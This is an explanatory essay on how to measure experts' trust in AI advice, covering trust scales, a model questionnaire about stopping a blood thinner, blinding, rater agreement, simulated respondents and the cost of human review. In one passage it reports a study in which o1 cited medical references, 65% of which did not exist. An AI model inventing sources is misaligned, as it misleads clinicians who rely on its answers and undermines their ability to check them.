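To measure trust as an attitude, researchers usually prefer a scale with several items, because the quirks of any one item matter less. The most popular is a set of twelve statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for use with automation. Seven express trust ("I am confident in the system") and five distrust. Many researchers reverse the distrust scores and average all twelve, which assumes that distrust is the opposite of trust.

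*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption with 1,485 American adults. Each watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system worked properly and the other didn't. Either the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, or the chatbot gave the sky's colour as brown. After each video, participants responded to the twelve statements, with "system" changed to "AI".

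The trust items clearly distinguished good systems from bad, with whether the system had worked accounting for 45% of the variation in trust scores. But a model with a single underlying attitude fitted the answers poorly. Its comparative fit index was 0.887, where 0.95 or more is good, compared with 0.952 for a model that separated trust and distrust. RMSEA, which should be below 0.06, was 0.157 for the single-attitude model and 0.103 for the two-attitude model, so even the better model missed that target. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust.

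The trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70, so people who scored higher on trust in a system generally scored lower on distrust, but some could score high on both. Visser and colleagues cite a description of that combination as pursuing opportunities while monitoring the risks, which resembles a conditional yes. All five distrust items are negative statements, so another possible explanation is that people simply answer negative statements differently.

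McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. After two studies of the same scale, they found it to be a valid and reliable measure of trust in AI. They also tested a short form, because twelve items are often too many for repeated use.

A scale validated in one setting may not work in another. *Beyond Risk Reduction* used a validated six-item scale of people's general readiness to trust automation, with data from a large national survey in China. Two of the items should have measured the same belief about competence, one worded positively and the other as wariness, but the answers to them were almost unrelated.

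*Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) reports a final scale with 14 items in two groups for people's initial trust in a product and 11 items in three groups for their trust after a task. An evaluator who compares scores from before and after a demonstration may therefore be comparing two different attitudes.

Researchers also often adapt existing scales. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications change the items of a validated questionnaire, usually without testing it again. *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* reports that no existing scale is accepted by everybody, so it combines and refines existing ones. One of its items is "Smart (AI) technology cares about our well-being", which a cardiologist would probably find hard to apply to advice about a blood thinner.

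A validated scale is therefore the right choice for measuring an attitude and comparing the results with other studies, but a poor one for predicting whether the expert will follow the advice, because none of its items mentions doing so. Scharowski and colleagues argue that single items can't capture something as complex as trust. That objection is much weaker for an item about one definite action, which isn't complex in the same way.

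Asking respondents for the chance, out of 100, that they would follow the advice is better than asking for a yes or no, because people differ in how likely an action must be before they answer "yes". Economists were slow to accept this kind of question. Dominitz and Manski (1994), in *Using Expectations Data to Study Subjective Income Expectations*, report that most economists had given up on survey data about expectations by the mid-1960s, after years of vague questions such as whether "you people will be making more money or less". They argue that the failure of such questions doesn't show that precise ones would fail too.

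Their telephone survey suggests that people can answer precise questions. Of 622 Americans, 437 gave usable answers to a whole series of questions about the percent chance that their income would fall below various amounts, while only 390 answered the questions about what their household had earned in the past year. The response rate rose with education, from 44% among people without a high school diploma to 77% among those who had been to college, which is encouraging for surveys of specialists.

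Juster (1966) tested both formats on the same households, which answered a standard survey about their buying intentions and, a few days later, rated their chances of buying from 0 to 10. Over the next six months they bought 67 cars, only 25 of which went to households that had said they would definitely, probably or maybe buy one within the year. Among the 300 households that had said no, the ratings separated more likely buyers from less likely ones. The 180 that put their chance at zero for every period up to two years bought 8 cars, a rate of 4%, while the 120 that gave at least one chance above zero bought 24, a rate of 20%.

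Probabilities have faults too. The households put their average chance of buying a car within six months at 12%, and 17% bought one, even though a strike had cut the supply. Among those who had already said they would buy, the six-month rating was almost no help in picking out the ones who did. And people contradict themselves: 3 of the 14 households that "definitely" intended to buy within six months rated their chance at zero a few days later. (One or two of the contradictory answers came from households that had bought the car in the meantime, which is a good excuse.)

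The evaluator can also ask for a choice between the AI and a named human: "For this decision, would you rather have the system's recommendation or Dr Okafor's?" This specifies the alternative to the AI, which the other formats leave open unless the writer adds it. It suits a hospital that is deciding who or what should advise junior doctors at night. But the result depends on Dr Okafor, and a respondent may choose her out of loyalty. The answer also shows only a preference, because a cardiologist who would happily follow either and one who would follow neither both have to pick one.

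### A model questionnaire

This version covers one decision in one case. An evaluator would need several cases and have to change the details for another specialty.

> **The case.** You are the cardiologist responsible for a 74-year-old man who takes a blood thinner and has a hip operation next week. From his notes, you would stop the drug two days before surgery. The system you have just seen recommends stopping it five days before. Stopping too early could cause a stroke, and stopping too late could cause heavy bleeding in surgery. You have to give him his instructions today.
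>
> A "further check" means that someone, possibly you, goes back through his case before he gets those instructions.
>
> **1. What would you do?**
> - Follow the system's recommendation without a further check
> - Follow it only if a further check supports it
> - Keep to my own plan
>
> **2. If you chose a further check:**
> - Who would do it? (You / another cardiologist / a pharmacist / someone else: ____)
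> - What would they look at? (The recommendation only / the recommendation and its reasons / the patient's full notes)
> - Could they reject the recommendation? (Yes / no, they could only comment)
> - How many minutes should it take? ____
> - If nobody could do the check today, what would you do? (Follow the recommendation / keep to my own plan)
>
> **3. For everyone:** Think of the next 100 patients like this one for whom the system's recommendation differs from your own plan. For how many would you follow the system:
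> - if nobody could check its advice first? ____
> - if another cardiologist reviewed every case first? ____
>
> **4. If you chose your own plan, what was the main reason?**
> - I think I am right more often than the system
> - The system's mistakes would do more harm than mine
> - I would take the blame if the system was wrong
> - Another reason: ____

The last part of question 2 matters most for a hospital that is short of staff. Among people who want a check, it separates those who would go ahead without one from those who wouldn't, two groups that the answer "yes, with oversight" combines.

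Question 3 goes to everyone because people who tick the same box can still have very different numbers in mind. The evaluator should leave out any example answer, such as "for instance, 70", because respondents may drift towards it. Dominitz and Manski asked people for their lowest and highest possible incomes first, partly to reduce that effect. If a respondent keeps to her own plan in question 1 and then writes 80 in both parts of question 3, the evaluator should ask her about it and record both answers. She may have misread one of the questions or think this patient is one of the other 20.

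Anyone who also wants a trust score can add the twelve-item scale at the end and report trust and distrust separately. Putting the scale first could influence the answers about the case, because five of its statements prompt people to think about what is wrong with the system.

The evaluator can test the wording by giving it to a random half of the panel and another version to the other half, as Juster did with his households. With a panel of 100 experts, if about half of each group chose a given answer, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be roughly 20 percentage points. A panel of this size can therefore detect only large effects of wording.

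## Choosing the experts and what they see

Cardiologists who make this decision every week will answer even a carefully worded question differently from professors who last treated a patient ten years ago. The answers also depend on which of the system's recommendations the panel has read. Researchers therefore need to choose both the experts and the recommendations deliberately, even though it is easier to recruit whoever replies and show them as many cases as fit into half an hour.

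### Who counts as an expert

An expert could be someone who knows the subject, someone responsible for high-stakes decisions, or someone who has used the system, and these are often different people.

Raters need at least to know the subject, because without that knowledge they can't tell good advice from bad. But knowledge tends to come with confidence, and specialists who overrate their own accuracy will be too reluctant to follow the AI's advice.

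People who are responsible for the decision know what the ward is like on a busy day and expect to be blamed for mistakes. They may therefore answer more cautiously than academics who think the system is just as accurate. Suppose half of the invented panel carries this responsibility, and 5 of those 50 answer "yes", compared with 13 of the other 50, for a total of 18. If the panel instead had 80 responsible cardiologists and 20 academics, and each group answered "yes" at the same rate as before, the total would be about 13.

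Experts who have used the system can judge its accuracy from its record instead of guessing. But a panel of long-term users leaves out people who gave up on the system early, so an evaluator should invite them too. Staff who helped build or buy the system have a stake in the result.

General familiarity with AI is a poor substitute for any of this. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants judged the reasoning in comments that carried different labels for who wrote them. The labels swayed their ratings even though they reported high AI expertise and frequent use.

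Recruitment can also skew a panel. For *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses*, Blankson (2026) recruited physicians through professional contacts, who passed the invitation on to colleagues. The 52 physicians who completed the survey ranked anonymised answers to patients' questions from Reddit. GPT-4 got an average rank of 1.63, Meta AI 1.83 and verified physicians 2.53, where 1 is best. More than half of the raters had practised for less than five years, and only nine for more than fifteen. Those nine also preferred the AI answers, but they are too few to show that experience makes no difference. Blankson also reports that Meta AI was slightly ahead in Europe, but that result comes from only one physician.

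An evaluator should record how often each panellist makes the decision, whether they are responsible for it and how long they have used the system, then group the panellists by these characteristics and report each group's answers separately. Some groups will be small because experts are scarce, which is also why so many experiments on reliance use students or online volunteers.

### How many cases, and which ones

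If a system has an error rate of e and its errors are independent, the chance that n cases contain no error is (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 3%, the chance that ten cases contain no error is about 74% (0.97¹⁰).

| Cases shown | Chance of no error if 3% are wrong | Chance of no error if 6% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 54% |
| 30 | 40% | 16% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.2% |

The cardiologist in the earlier worked case believed that the system was wrong 3% of the time and that she was wrong 6% of the time. Seeing the system get ten out of ten cases right would barely help her check this, because a system no better than she is would also do so more often than not. Even a system that was wrong 26% of the time would do so about once in twenty attempts.

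Adding panellists doesn't solve this. If all 100 see the same ten cases, the panel has seen only ten cases. If each sees a different ten, the panel covers 1,000 cases and about 30 errors, but about 74 of the panellists will see no errors at all. The others may give lower ratings simply because of the cases they drew.

The evaluator can instead deliberately include known errors in the set, as Choudhury and colleagues did, where 11 of their 21 recommendations were errors. If only 3% had been errors, each clinician would have needed to read about 370 cases to see 11 of them.

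But seeding distorts how common each kind of mistake appears. If Choudhury's participants had accepted and rejected advice at the same rates with a system that was wrong in 3% of cases, in 1,000 cases they would have followed 15 wrong recommendations and rejected about 160 right ones. Underreliance, the rarer mistake in the experiment, would have been by far the more common one. The rates probably would have changed, however, because people who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them.

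A seeded set is therefore useful for testing whether experts can tell right advice from wrong, but not for asking whether they would trust the system. Experts who have just seen the system fail in half of the cases will judge it as if it always failed that often. The evaluator should ask about overall trust using a representative set, or at least tell the experts the true error rate first.

A representative set also needs enough unusual patients. The Science Media Centre, which collects experts' comments for journalists, published one about a study in which a language model had outperformed physicians. The expert objected that nobody knew whether the model's errors were concentrated among elderly patients, non-English speakers or people with atypical symptoms. An overall error rate of 3% could mean 1% for most patients and 21% for an unusual tenth of them. An evaluator who picked ten typical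 patients would then see no errors about 90% of the time.

### Whether the experts know it is an AI

People often rate the same text differently when they think a machine wrote it. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), participants gave AI-written health information an average trust score of 4.07 out of 5 when the label named a human professional and 3.87 when it named an AI. Human-written information scored 4.01 and 3.76 under the same labels. Participants trusted the AI-written text slightly more under either label, but they trusted both kinds of text less when the label named an AI.

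The effect was larger in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026). Participants rated the overall quality of AI advice about half a standard deviation higher when it was labeled as an expert's than when it had no label (d = 0.47). The label made comparatively little difference to ratings of the experts' advice.

Blinding removes this effect by hiding the source, but many studies don't report using it. A 2024 review, *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, covered 142 studies. Of these, 41 reported that their raters were blinded, 20 used unblinded raters, and 80 gave no information about blinding.

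Blinding experts to the source gives a fairer rating of the advice, but it leaves out part of what a would-trust question should measure. The cardiologist on the ward will know that the recommendation comes from a machine, and the hospital also wants to learn how she reacts to that. An evaluator can get both by asking experts to rate correctness blind, then revealing the source and asking whether they would trust the advice. The blind rating has to come first because experts can't forget the source once they know it.

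The evaluator can measure the effect of the source label by varying it at random. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes one such design, in which some participants see correct labels, some see none and some see wrong ones. Different participants see each scenario with advice from a different source (AI, expert or online community), so an easy scenario can't favour one source.

Raters may still guess the source of a response after the name is removed, because a chatbot's headings and constant politeness can be easy to recognise. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters saw four anonymised replies to each of two requests for advice, and at the end marked the ones they thought an AI had written.

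In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit and colleagues (2026) had five physicians at an Israeli hospital rate AI answers with and without blinding. In the first stage, each physician put five real clinical dilemmas to GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, an AI model designed for healthcare, and rated each model's final answer knowing which model had written it. In the second stage, each physician submitted five new dilemmas and received four answers to each. Researchers had obtained three from the same models and written the fourth without AI. All four had a similar layout, length and style, and the physicians didn't know which was which.

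Median satisfaction with the AI answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90). This doesn't rule out an effect of blinding, because the dilemmas and the people questioning the models also changed between the stages. Either change could have cancelled out an effect of knowing the source. Five physicians is also a very small sample.

The physicians were about equally satisfied with the answers from o1 and OpenEvidence, even though 65% of o1's references to medical literature did not exist and all of OpenEvidence's did. Across all the AI answers, satisfaction correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the quality of the references.

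Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, as an explanation. A simpler one is that the physicians didn't look up the references. None of the eight statements they rated mentioned references, and the hospital's ethics board had barred them from using the answers to treat patients, so an invented reference couldn't harm a patient. The study also didn't measure whether the advice was correct, and correct advice can come with invented references. But the result shows that a satisfied physician may not have checked the sources, so evaluators who need sources checked should ask the experts to check them and record whether they did.

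### Whether they learn the right answer

Experts who never find out which recommendations were wrong can only rate how convincing the advice was. If they find out after each case, they can rate the system's record, but a single memorable error may affect their rating too much. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) cites a 2015 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people avoided betting on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

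Immediate feedback is also unrealistic for many decisions. The cardiologist may not learn for days that her patient bled during surgery, and he might have bled whatever she had advised. The evaluator can ask for ratings before and after revealing the right answers. A large drop would mean that the first ratings depended on the experts missing errors.

### What they know about the person affected

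Advice that suits one person can be dangerous for another. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to eat a little less is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner, but not for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

One study tested how much safety ratings change when the evaluator has details about the user. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about health and personal finance that contained no information about the person asking. An evaluator then rated the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), either for a generic user or for a user with a specific profile. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the profiles, which covered users with low, medium and high vulnerability.

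| Average across the three models | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Financial advice | 4.8 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

The safety rating for the same advice fell from about 5 (safe) when the user's circumstances were left out to about 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable users. It rose slightly for the least vulnerable users. An evaluator who omits these circumstances therefore gets a rating for an imagined average user.

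However, the evaluator in this study was a language model, OpenAI's o3, given two different prompts, and Kempermann and colleagues did not validate its scores against human experts. The direction of the effect is plausible, but a model given a list of someone's vulnerabilities may mark advice down more than a doctor would, so the two-point drop is a poor guide to how much human ratings would change.

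A second experiment added up to five personal details to the questions, so that the models could adapt their advice. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the ratings made without a profile. Raters therefore still need information about the user, even when the models have been given some.

In the blood-thinner case, the experts should see at least what the cardiologist would see in the notes. Stopping the drug five days before surgery may be sensible if the patient's kidneys clear it slowly, but needlessly risky otherwise. The evaluator should also record what information the AI system received, because an expert may otherwise blame it for ignoring a fact it didn't have.

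### Measuring agreement

If several experts rate the same cases, the evaluator can measure how far they agree. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which they give the same answer, but this can be misleading because some agreement is expected by chance. Suppose two cardiologists each reject five of 100 recommendations and accept the rest, with no rejection in common. They agree on 90% of cases, slightly less than the 90.5% expected by chance (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05).

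Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05, so the two cardiologists agree slightly less than chance would predict. If two of each cardiologist's five rejections had matched, kappa would have been 0.37. Kappa is unstable when nearly all the answers are alike, which is likely if most of the advice is good. *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness* (2026), in which ten rheumatology experts rated AI answers, lists low agreement coefficients among its limitations and connects them to how the ratings were distributed.

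For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, even when some answers are missing. An alpha of 0 means agreement is at the level expected by chance, and researchers usually want at least 0.67 before they draw conclusions.

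In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to people with mental health problems. They used five-point scales for eight factors, such as empathy and potential harm. They first practised with the scales together for 90 minutes, and they didn't know which of four models had written each response.

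The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on every factor, with ICCs from 0.087 to 0.295. For all the ratings together the ICC was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation came from differences between the responses. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the ICC to 0.525. By the standard formula for averages, an average would need nine such raters to pass 0.75.

More raters would make the average more stable, but Jafari and colleagues doubt that the average would then be meaningful. Their best evidence comes from the factor for boundaries and ethical disclaimers, which had an alpha of −0.203. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4.

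The raters explained the difference in interviews. Rater C gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. An average of 3 would describe neither view. Jafari and colleagues argue that more discussion couldn't settle this without making one psychiatrist give up a defensible position. They are probably right about the values, but the question is also part of the problem. Evaluators could ask one question about whether the response says it comes from an AI, which the two raters should agree on, and another about whether it ought to.

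The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, where the average deviation was 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for responses about ADHD. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was statistically significant but small. The results on harm are harder to interpret, because the paper says in one place that 5 is the best score on every factor and in another that higher harm scores mean more harm. Rater C gave the highest harm scores, but it is unclear whether Rater C considered the responses very dangerous or very safe.

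Jafari and colleagues had only three psychiatrists as raters, so each clinical philosophy they describe belongs to one person. Each psychiatrist also rated each response only once, so the study can't show how often they would have changed their ratings on a second look. An evaluator can check this by repeating a few cases later in the session.

What disagreement means on a would-trust panel depends on the question. If experts disagree about whether the advice is correct, either some of them are wrong or the case is unclear, and the evaluator should find out which. Experts who disagree about whether they would follow the advice may all be right, because they differ in skill and in the blame they expect. Blankson calculated no agreement statistic on the grounds that the rankings were personal preferences. That is reasonable for preferences, but the physicians also ranked accuracy.

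Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they rate anything, then reporting the ratings by approach. A would-trust panel could do the same by first asking each cardiologist what role, if any, AI should have in the decision. Cases on which the panel disagrees deserve closer review before anyone uses the system on similar patients.

### Using a language model instead

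Experts are expensive and slow to reply, so an evaluator might ask a language model to answer as a cardiologist would. Bo and colleagues tested models' statements about trust as well as their choices.

They first asked eight models from 2023 and 2024 to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm for 27 tasks, from diagnosing disease to recommending music. All eight trusted the human more on average, by between 5 and 31 points on a scale from 1 to 100. The gap varied across tasks much as it had for people in a 2019 survey, so the models look like promising substitutes for human respondents.

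The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. In half of the trials the human was right 90% of the time and the algorithm 50%, and in the other half the reverse. A model that always bet on the more accurate of the two would have chosen each equally often, but the models usually favoured the algorithm. For heart disease, they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the cardiologist 35%, and had no preference in the rest.

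In January 2026 Bo and colleagues repeated both tests with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average gap in stated trust had nearly disappeared, and the models rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse. They were also much better at betting on the more accurate predictor. Their ratings favoured algorithms more than their bets did, the opposite of the earlier result.

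A panel of the older models would therefore have reported distrust of algorithms, and a panel of the newer ones a mild preference for them, even if cardiologists' views had stayed the same. The ratings also didn't reliably match the models' own choices, so they are weak evidence of what a cardiologist would choose. Bo and colleagues suggest that newer models may be less suitable for simulating people because they are better at the calculation. A model also faces no complaint or hearing if the patient has a stroke, and can only estimate how much that risk matters to a cardiologist.

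A model can still help test a questionnaire, for instance by pointing out ambiguous wording or a missing detail in a case. Anyone who wants to use the model's ratings should first have it answer the same questions as a group of real experts, compare the results case by case, and repeat the comparison whenever the model changes.

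## Reading "yes, with oversight"

Even when a panel is well chosen and has seen a fair set of cases, its 61 answers can be hard to interpret. Two cardiologists who both tick "yes, with oversight" may agree about very little. One might think the system is fairly good, while the other thinks it is superb but would want a second person to check anyone's plan for stopping a blood thinner, including her own.

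### Four things the answer could mean

The cardiologist may be using "with oversight" to say that she trusts the system moderately, more than a "no" would imply but less than a plain "yes". If so, we would expect her to drop the condition once the system gets good enough.

She may instead be judging the AI and its reviewer together. Perhaps she thinks the AI is mediocre but knows that the hospital's pharmacists will catch its mistakes. Her "yes" then mostly reflects her trust in the pharmacists, and she would change her answer if worse reviewers replaced them.

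Or she may be stating a professional duty. A pharmacist who checks every chemotherapy prescription does so no matter how good the prescribing doctor is. A cardiologist who applies that principle to AI would ask for oversight of any tool, so the evaluator learns almost nothing about this one from her answer. Most of the health professionals in the interviews described earlier may have meant something like this.

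She may also be undecided. "Yes, with oversight" is then a safe answer, because it sounds responsible and doesn't commit her to anything specific. Undecided people tend to choose middle options on any topic.

A follow-up question can help to identify each of these:

| Reading | Follow-up question | Answer that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Middling trust | "If the system made a tenth as many mistakes, would you follow it without a check?" | Yes |
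| A different system | "If the only reviewer available were a newly qualified doctor with two minutes per case, would you still follow the advice?" | No |
| Professional duty | "Would you want the same check on any other tool that advised you on this, however good its record?" | Yes |
| Safe option | "If the form had offered 'I don't know enough to say', would you have ticked it?" | Yes |

The question about middling trust isn't enough on its own, because someone who was judging the AI and the reviewer together might also drop the check if the system made a tenth as many mistakes, since so little would be left to catch. The question about the newly qualified doctor separates the two. Someone judging the AI and the reviewer together would trust the advice less with a weak reviewer, but someone who only meant "fairly" would answer the same. The evaluator should therefore put all four questions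 to everyone who gave a conditional answer and look at the pattern of answers. Some people will fit more than one reading, since a cardiologist can believe in a duty to check and also care who does it.

The split matters to anyone acting on the results. A better model could win over people with moderate trust, and a better reviewer would reassure those who judged the AI and the reviewer together, but neither would change the minds of people who think they have a duty to check.

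### What people seem to want from oversight

A small study of security experts suggests that a demand for oversight can go with low trust rather than moderate trust. Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Syntax*, asked ten people who work or do research in computer security to judge rules that a language model had written for an intrusion detection system, which raises an alert when network traffic matches a known pattern of attack. The experts then rated the tool on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave an average of 2.0 for how much they would trust it to run in an autonomous "suggest-and-deploy" mode, with seven of the ten giving a 1 or a 2. They gave an average of 4.3 for how necessary they felt a human in the loop was.

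The average rating of 4.3 may be wrong. An appendix lists one rating of 2, six of 3 and three of 4, which would average 3.2. The next question has the same breakdown, so somebody may have copied the wrong row. According to the main text, over 60% of the experts gave high ratings, which fits 4.3 better.

The same experts rated their confidence that a language model could understand a complex network "without human oversight" at 3.4 on average, and six of them gave a 4. So they were unwilling to let the tool act unsupervised even though they were fairly confident in what a model could understand unsupervised. A single rating of trust would have hidden that difference. A simple explanation for their unwillingness, which doesn't involve duty, is that many of the rules were bad. When Di Filippo and colleagues asked whether the experts would deploy particular rules as they stood, more than 70%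 of the answers were "no".

Most of the experts also thought the human reviewer would be responsible if an accepted rule failed in use. By that view, an expert who asks for oversight and then reviews the rules is offering to take responsibility for their failures.

These are the views of only ten people, four of whom had just one year of experience. The researchers contacted 137 potential participants to get the ten completed surveys.

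Other people seem to want oversight because it gives them some control, even if they can't do much with it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people in a university lab to predict how high-school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants could make their own predictions or use those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. More accurate predictions earned them more money. When participants couldn't change the model's predictions, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule half of them, 73% did.

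In a second experiment, with 816 people online, the researchers varied how much control participants had:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 points | 68% |
| 5 points | 71% |
| 10 points | 71% |

An adjustment of up to 2 points can barely reduce an average error of 17.5 points. The people who chose the model with that option changed its predictions by only 1.33 points on average. They are unlikely to have chosen it because they expected to fix its mistakes.

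If experts are similar to the participants, some of the 61 would be satisfied with a token review. But experts may well differ, because the participants were not professionals and had at most $5 to gain. The participants also made the adjustments themselves, whereas a cardiologist who asks for oversight may want someone else to provide it.

When the forecasts came from an earlier participant instead of a model, Dietvorst and colleagues again found that people were more willing to use them if they could modify them. So part of the demand for oversight may have nothing to do with AI, as the duty reading implies, although participants in a forecasting game have no professional duty.

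### Separate ratings for the AI, the reviewer and the pair

An evaluator who suspects that the panel is judging the AI and its reviewer together can ask for separate ratings of trust in the AI, the reviewer, and the two combined. If a cardiologist gives the AI a 3, the reviewing pharmacist a 6, and the pair a 6, her "yes, with oversight" depends on her trust in the pharmacist.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, used separate ratings of this kind in a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person rated their trust in an AI agent, a human worker and a human-AI team for nine of 45 tasks, which ranged from finding recipes to suggesting diagnoses. In their written answers, participants often favoured what the researchers call "bounded autonomy", where the AI does much of the work and people stay involved, oversee it or keep the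 final say. Someone who wanted any of these three arrangements could tick "yes, with oversight".

Experiments with non-experts suggest that an evaluator can't safely infer one of the ratings from the others. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan their courses with a simulated academic adviser. The adviser sometimes failed to notice that a course was invalid. In some versions an AI assistant then helped correct the mistake, and every participant ended up with a valid schedule. The mistakes lowered trust in the adviser, but the visible corrections didn't raise trust in the AI.

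In a medical version by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), 166 people imagined being patients having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot. In a joint analysis of the two experiments, the expert's mistakes again lowered ratings of the expert but left trust in the AI comparatively unaffected. Their effect on trust in the human-AI team was not statistically significant. People can therefore lose trust in one member of a team without trusting the other more, and without clearly changing how they rate the team.

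In these experiments the AI checked a person, which reverses the roles in the panel. The participants were also receiving advice rather than giving it. The same design is worth repeating with cardiologists and a pharmacist who corrects the AI. Until someone does that, evaluators should ask for all three ratings.

### Counting the conditional answers

The evaluator also has to decide how to code the 61 conditional answers. The share of the invented panel that would trust the system is 79% if they count as "yes" and 18% if they don't. A third method gives one point for "yes", half a point for "yes, with oversight" and nothing for "no", for a score of 48.5%.

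The choice can also change which of two systems looks better. Suppose the same panel assesses a second system, and 40 people answer "yes", 20 answer "yes, with oversight" and 40 answer "no".

| Coding of conditional answers | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Count as "yes" | 79% | 60% |
| Count as "no" | 18% | 40% |
| Count as half | 48.5% | 50% |

Evaluators can report the top row if they prefer the first system, or the middle row if they prefer the second. The bottom row makes two very different sets of answers look almost identical, even though it seems like a fair compromise.

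The evaluator should report all three shares, since readers can't work them out from a combined total, and give the exact wording of the options. Someone who needs a system for a night shift with no reviewer can then look at the 18%. Someone who has a reviewer for every case can add the 61% if they think their reviewer is the kind the panel had in mind.

Giving half a point to a conditional yes also assumes that the three options form a single scale, with "yes, with oversight" halfway between "no" and "yes". That is true only if everyone who would accept unreviewed advice prefers reviewed advice to none. The GP who saw no point in double-checking an AI tool's output may be an exception. If his clinic made him check everything, he might reasonably stop using the tool, so his order of preference would be "yes", then "no", then "yes, with oversight".

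### What a review is worth

Whether a review is worth having depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. As before, p is the system's accuracy and L the cost of an error. Let R be the cost of reviewing one case and c the share of the system's errors that the reviewer catches and puts right. Leave out any extra loss from taking the blame. The expected loss per case is then

without review: (1 − p)L

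with review: R + (1 − p)(1 − c)L

Suppose again that the system is right 97% of the time and an error means a loss of 1,000. Each review adds a loss of 10 for the reviewer's time and the delay. Without review, the expected loss is 0.03 × 1,000 = 30. If the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, the expected loss falls to 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 22. If the reviewer catches only 20%, it rises to 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 34, so the hospital would do better without the review.

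Review breaks even when the reviewer's catch rate, c, equals R / ((1 − p)L), which here is one third. Two cardiologists could agree about the system's accuracy, the harm an error would do and the cost of a review, and still be right to give different answers. One may be imagining a pharmacist who reads the notes, and the other a tired colleague clicking "approve". Their answers depend on the catch rate they assume, but evaluators don't ask about it, and the model questionnaire above doesn't include it either. An evaluator could add the question "Out of ten wrong recommendations, how many would this reviewer catch?"

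The catch rate that a review needs goes up as the system improves:

| System's accuracy | Loss without review | Catch rate at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 10% |
| 97% | 30 | 33% |
| 98.5% | 15 | 67% |
| 99% | 10 | 100% |

When the AI is 99% accurate, even a perfect reviewer adds no net benefit. This is a problem because reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

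Higher stakes reduce the share of errors a reviewer has to catch for the review to be worthwhile. If a review costs 10, an error causes a loss of 10,000, and the system is 97% accurate, the reviewer has to catch only 3.3% of errors. The loss, L, cancelled out when the cardiologist compared the system with herself, but it doesn't here, because a review costs the same however much harm an error does. Experts who ask for oversight only when the stakes are high may therefore be reasoning quite well.

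The formula favors review because it leaves out the possibility that reviewers overturn correct advice. Suppose the reviewer who catches 60% of errors also rejects 1% of correct recommendations, and each of these rejections leads to an error with a loss of 1,000. That adds 0.97 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 9.7 to the expected loss, for a total of 31.7, which is slightly worse than no review. A hospital would probably notice that its reviewer caught most errors, but it could easily miss that the reviewer also rejected one in every hundred correct recommendations.

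The same arithmetic shows why the options needn't form a single scale. Suppose the cardiologist's expected loss when she decides alone is 32, and the only available reviewer catches 20% of errors. Following the system without review is then her best option, with an expected loss of 30. Deciding alone is second, and following the system with review, supposedly the middle option, is worst, at 34.

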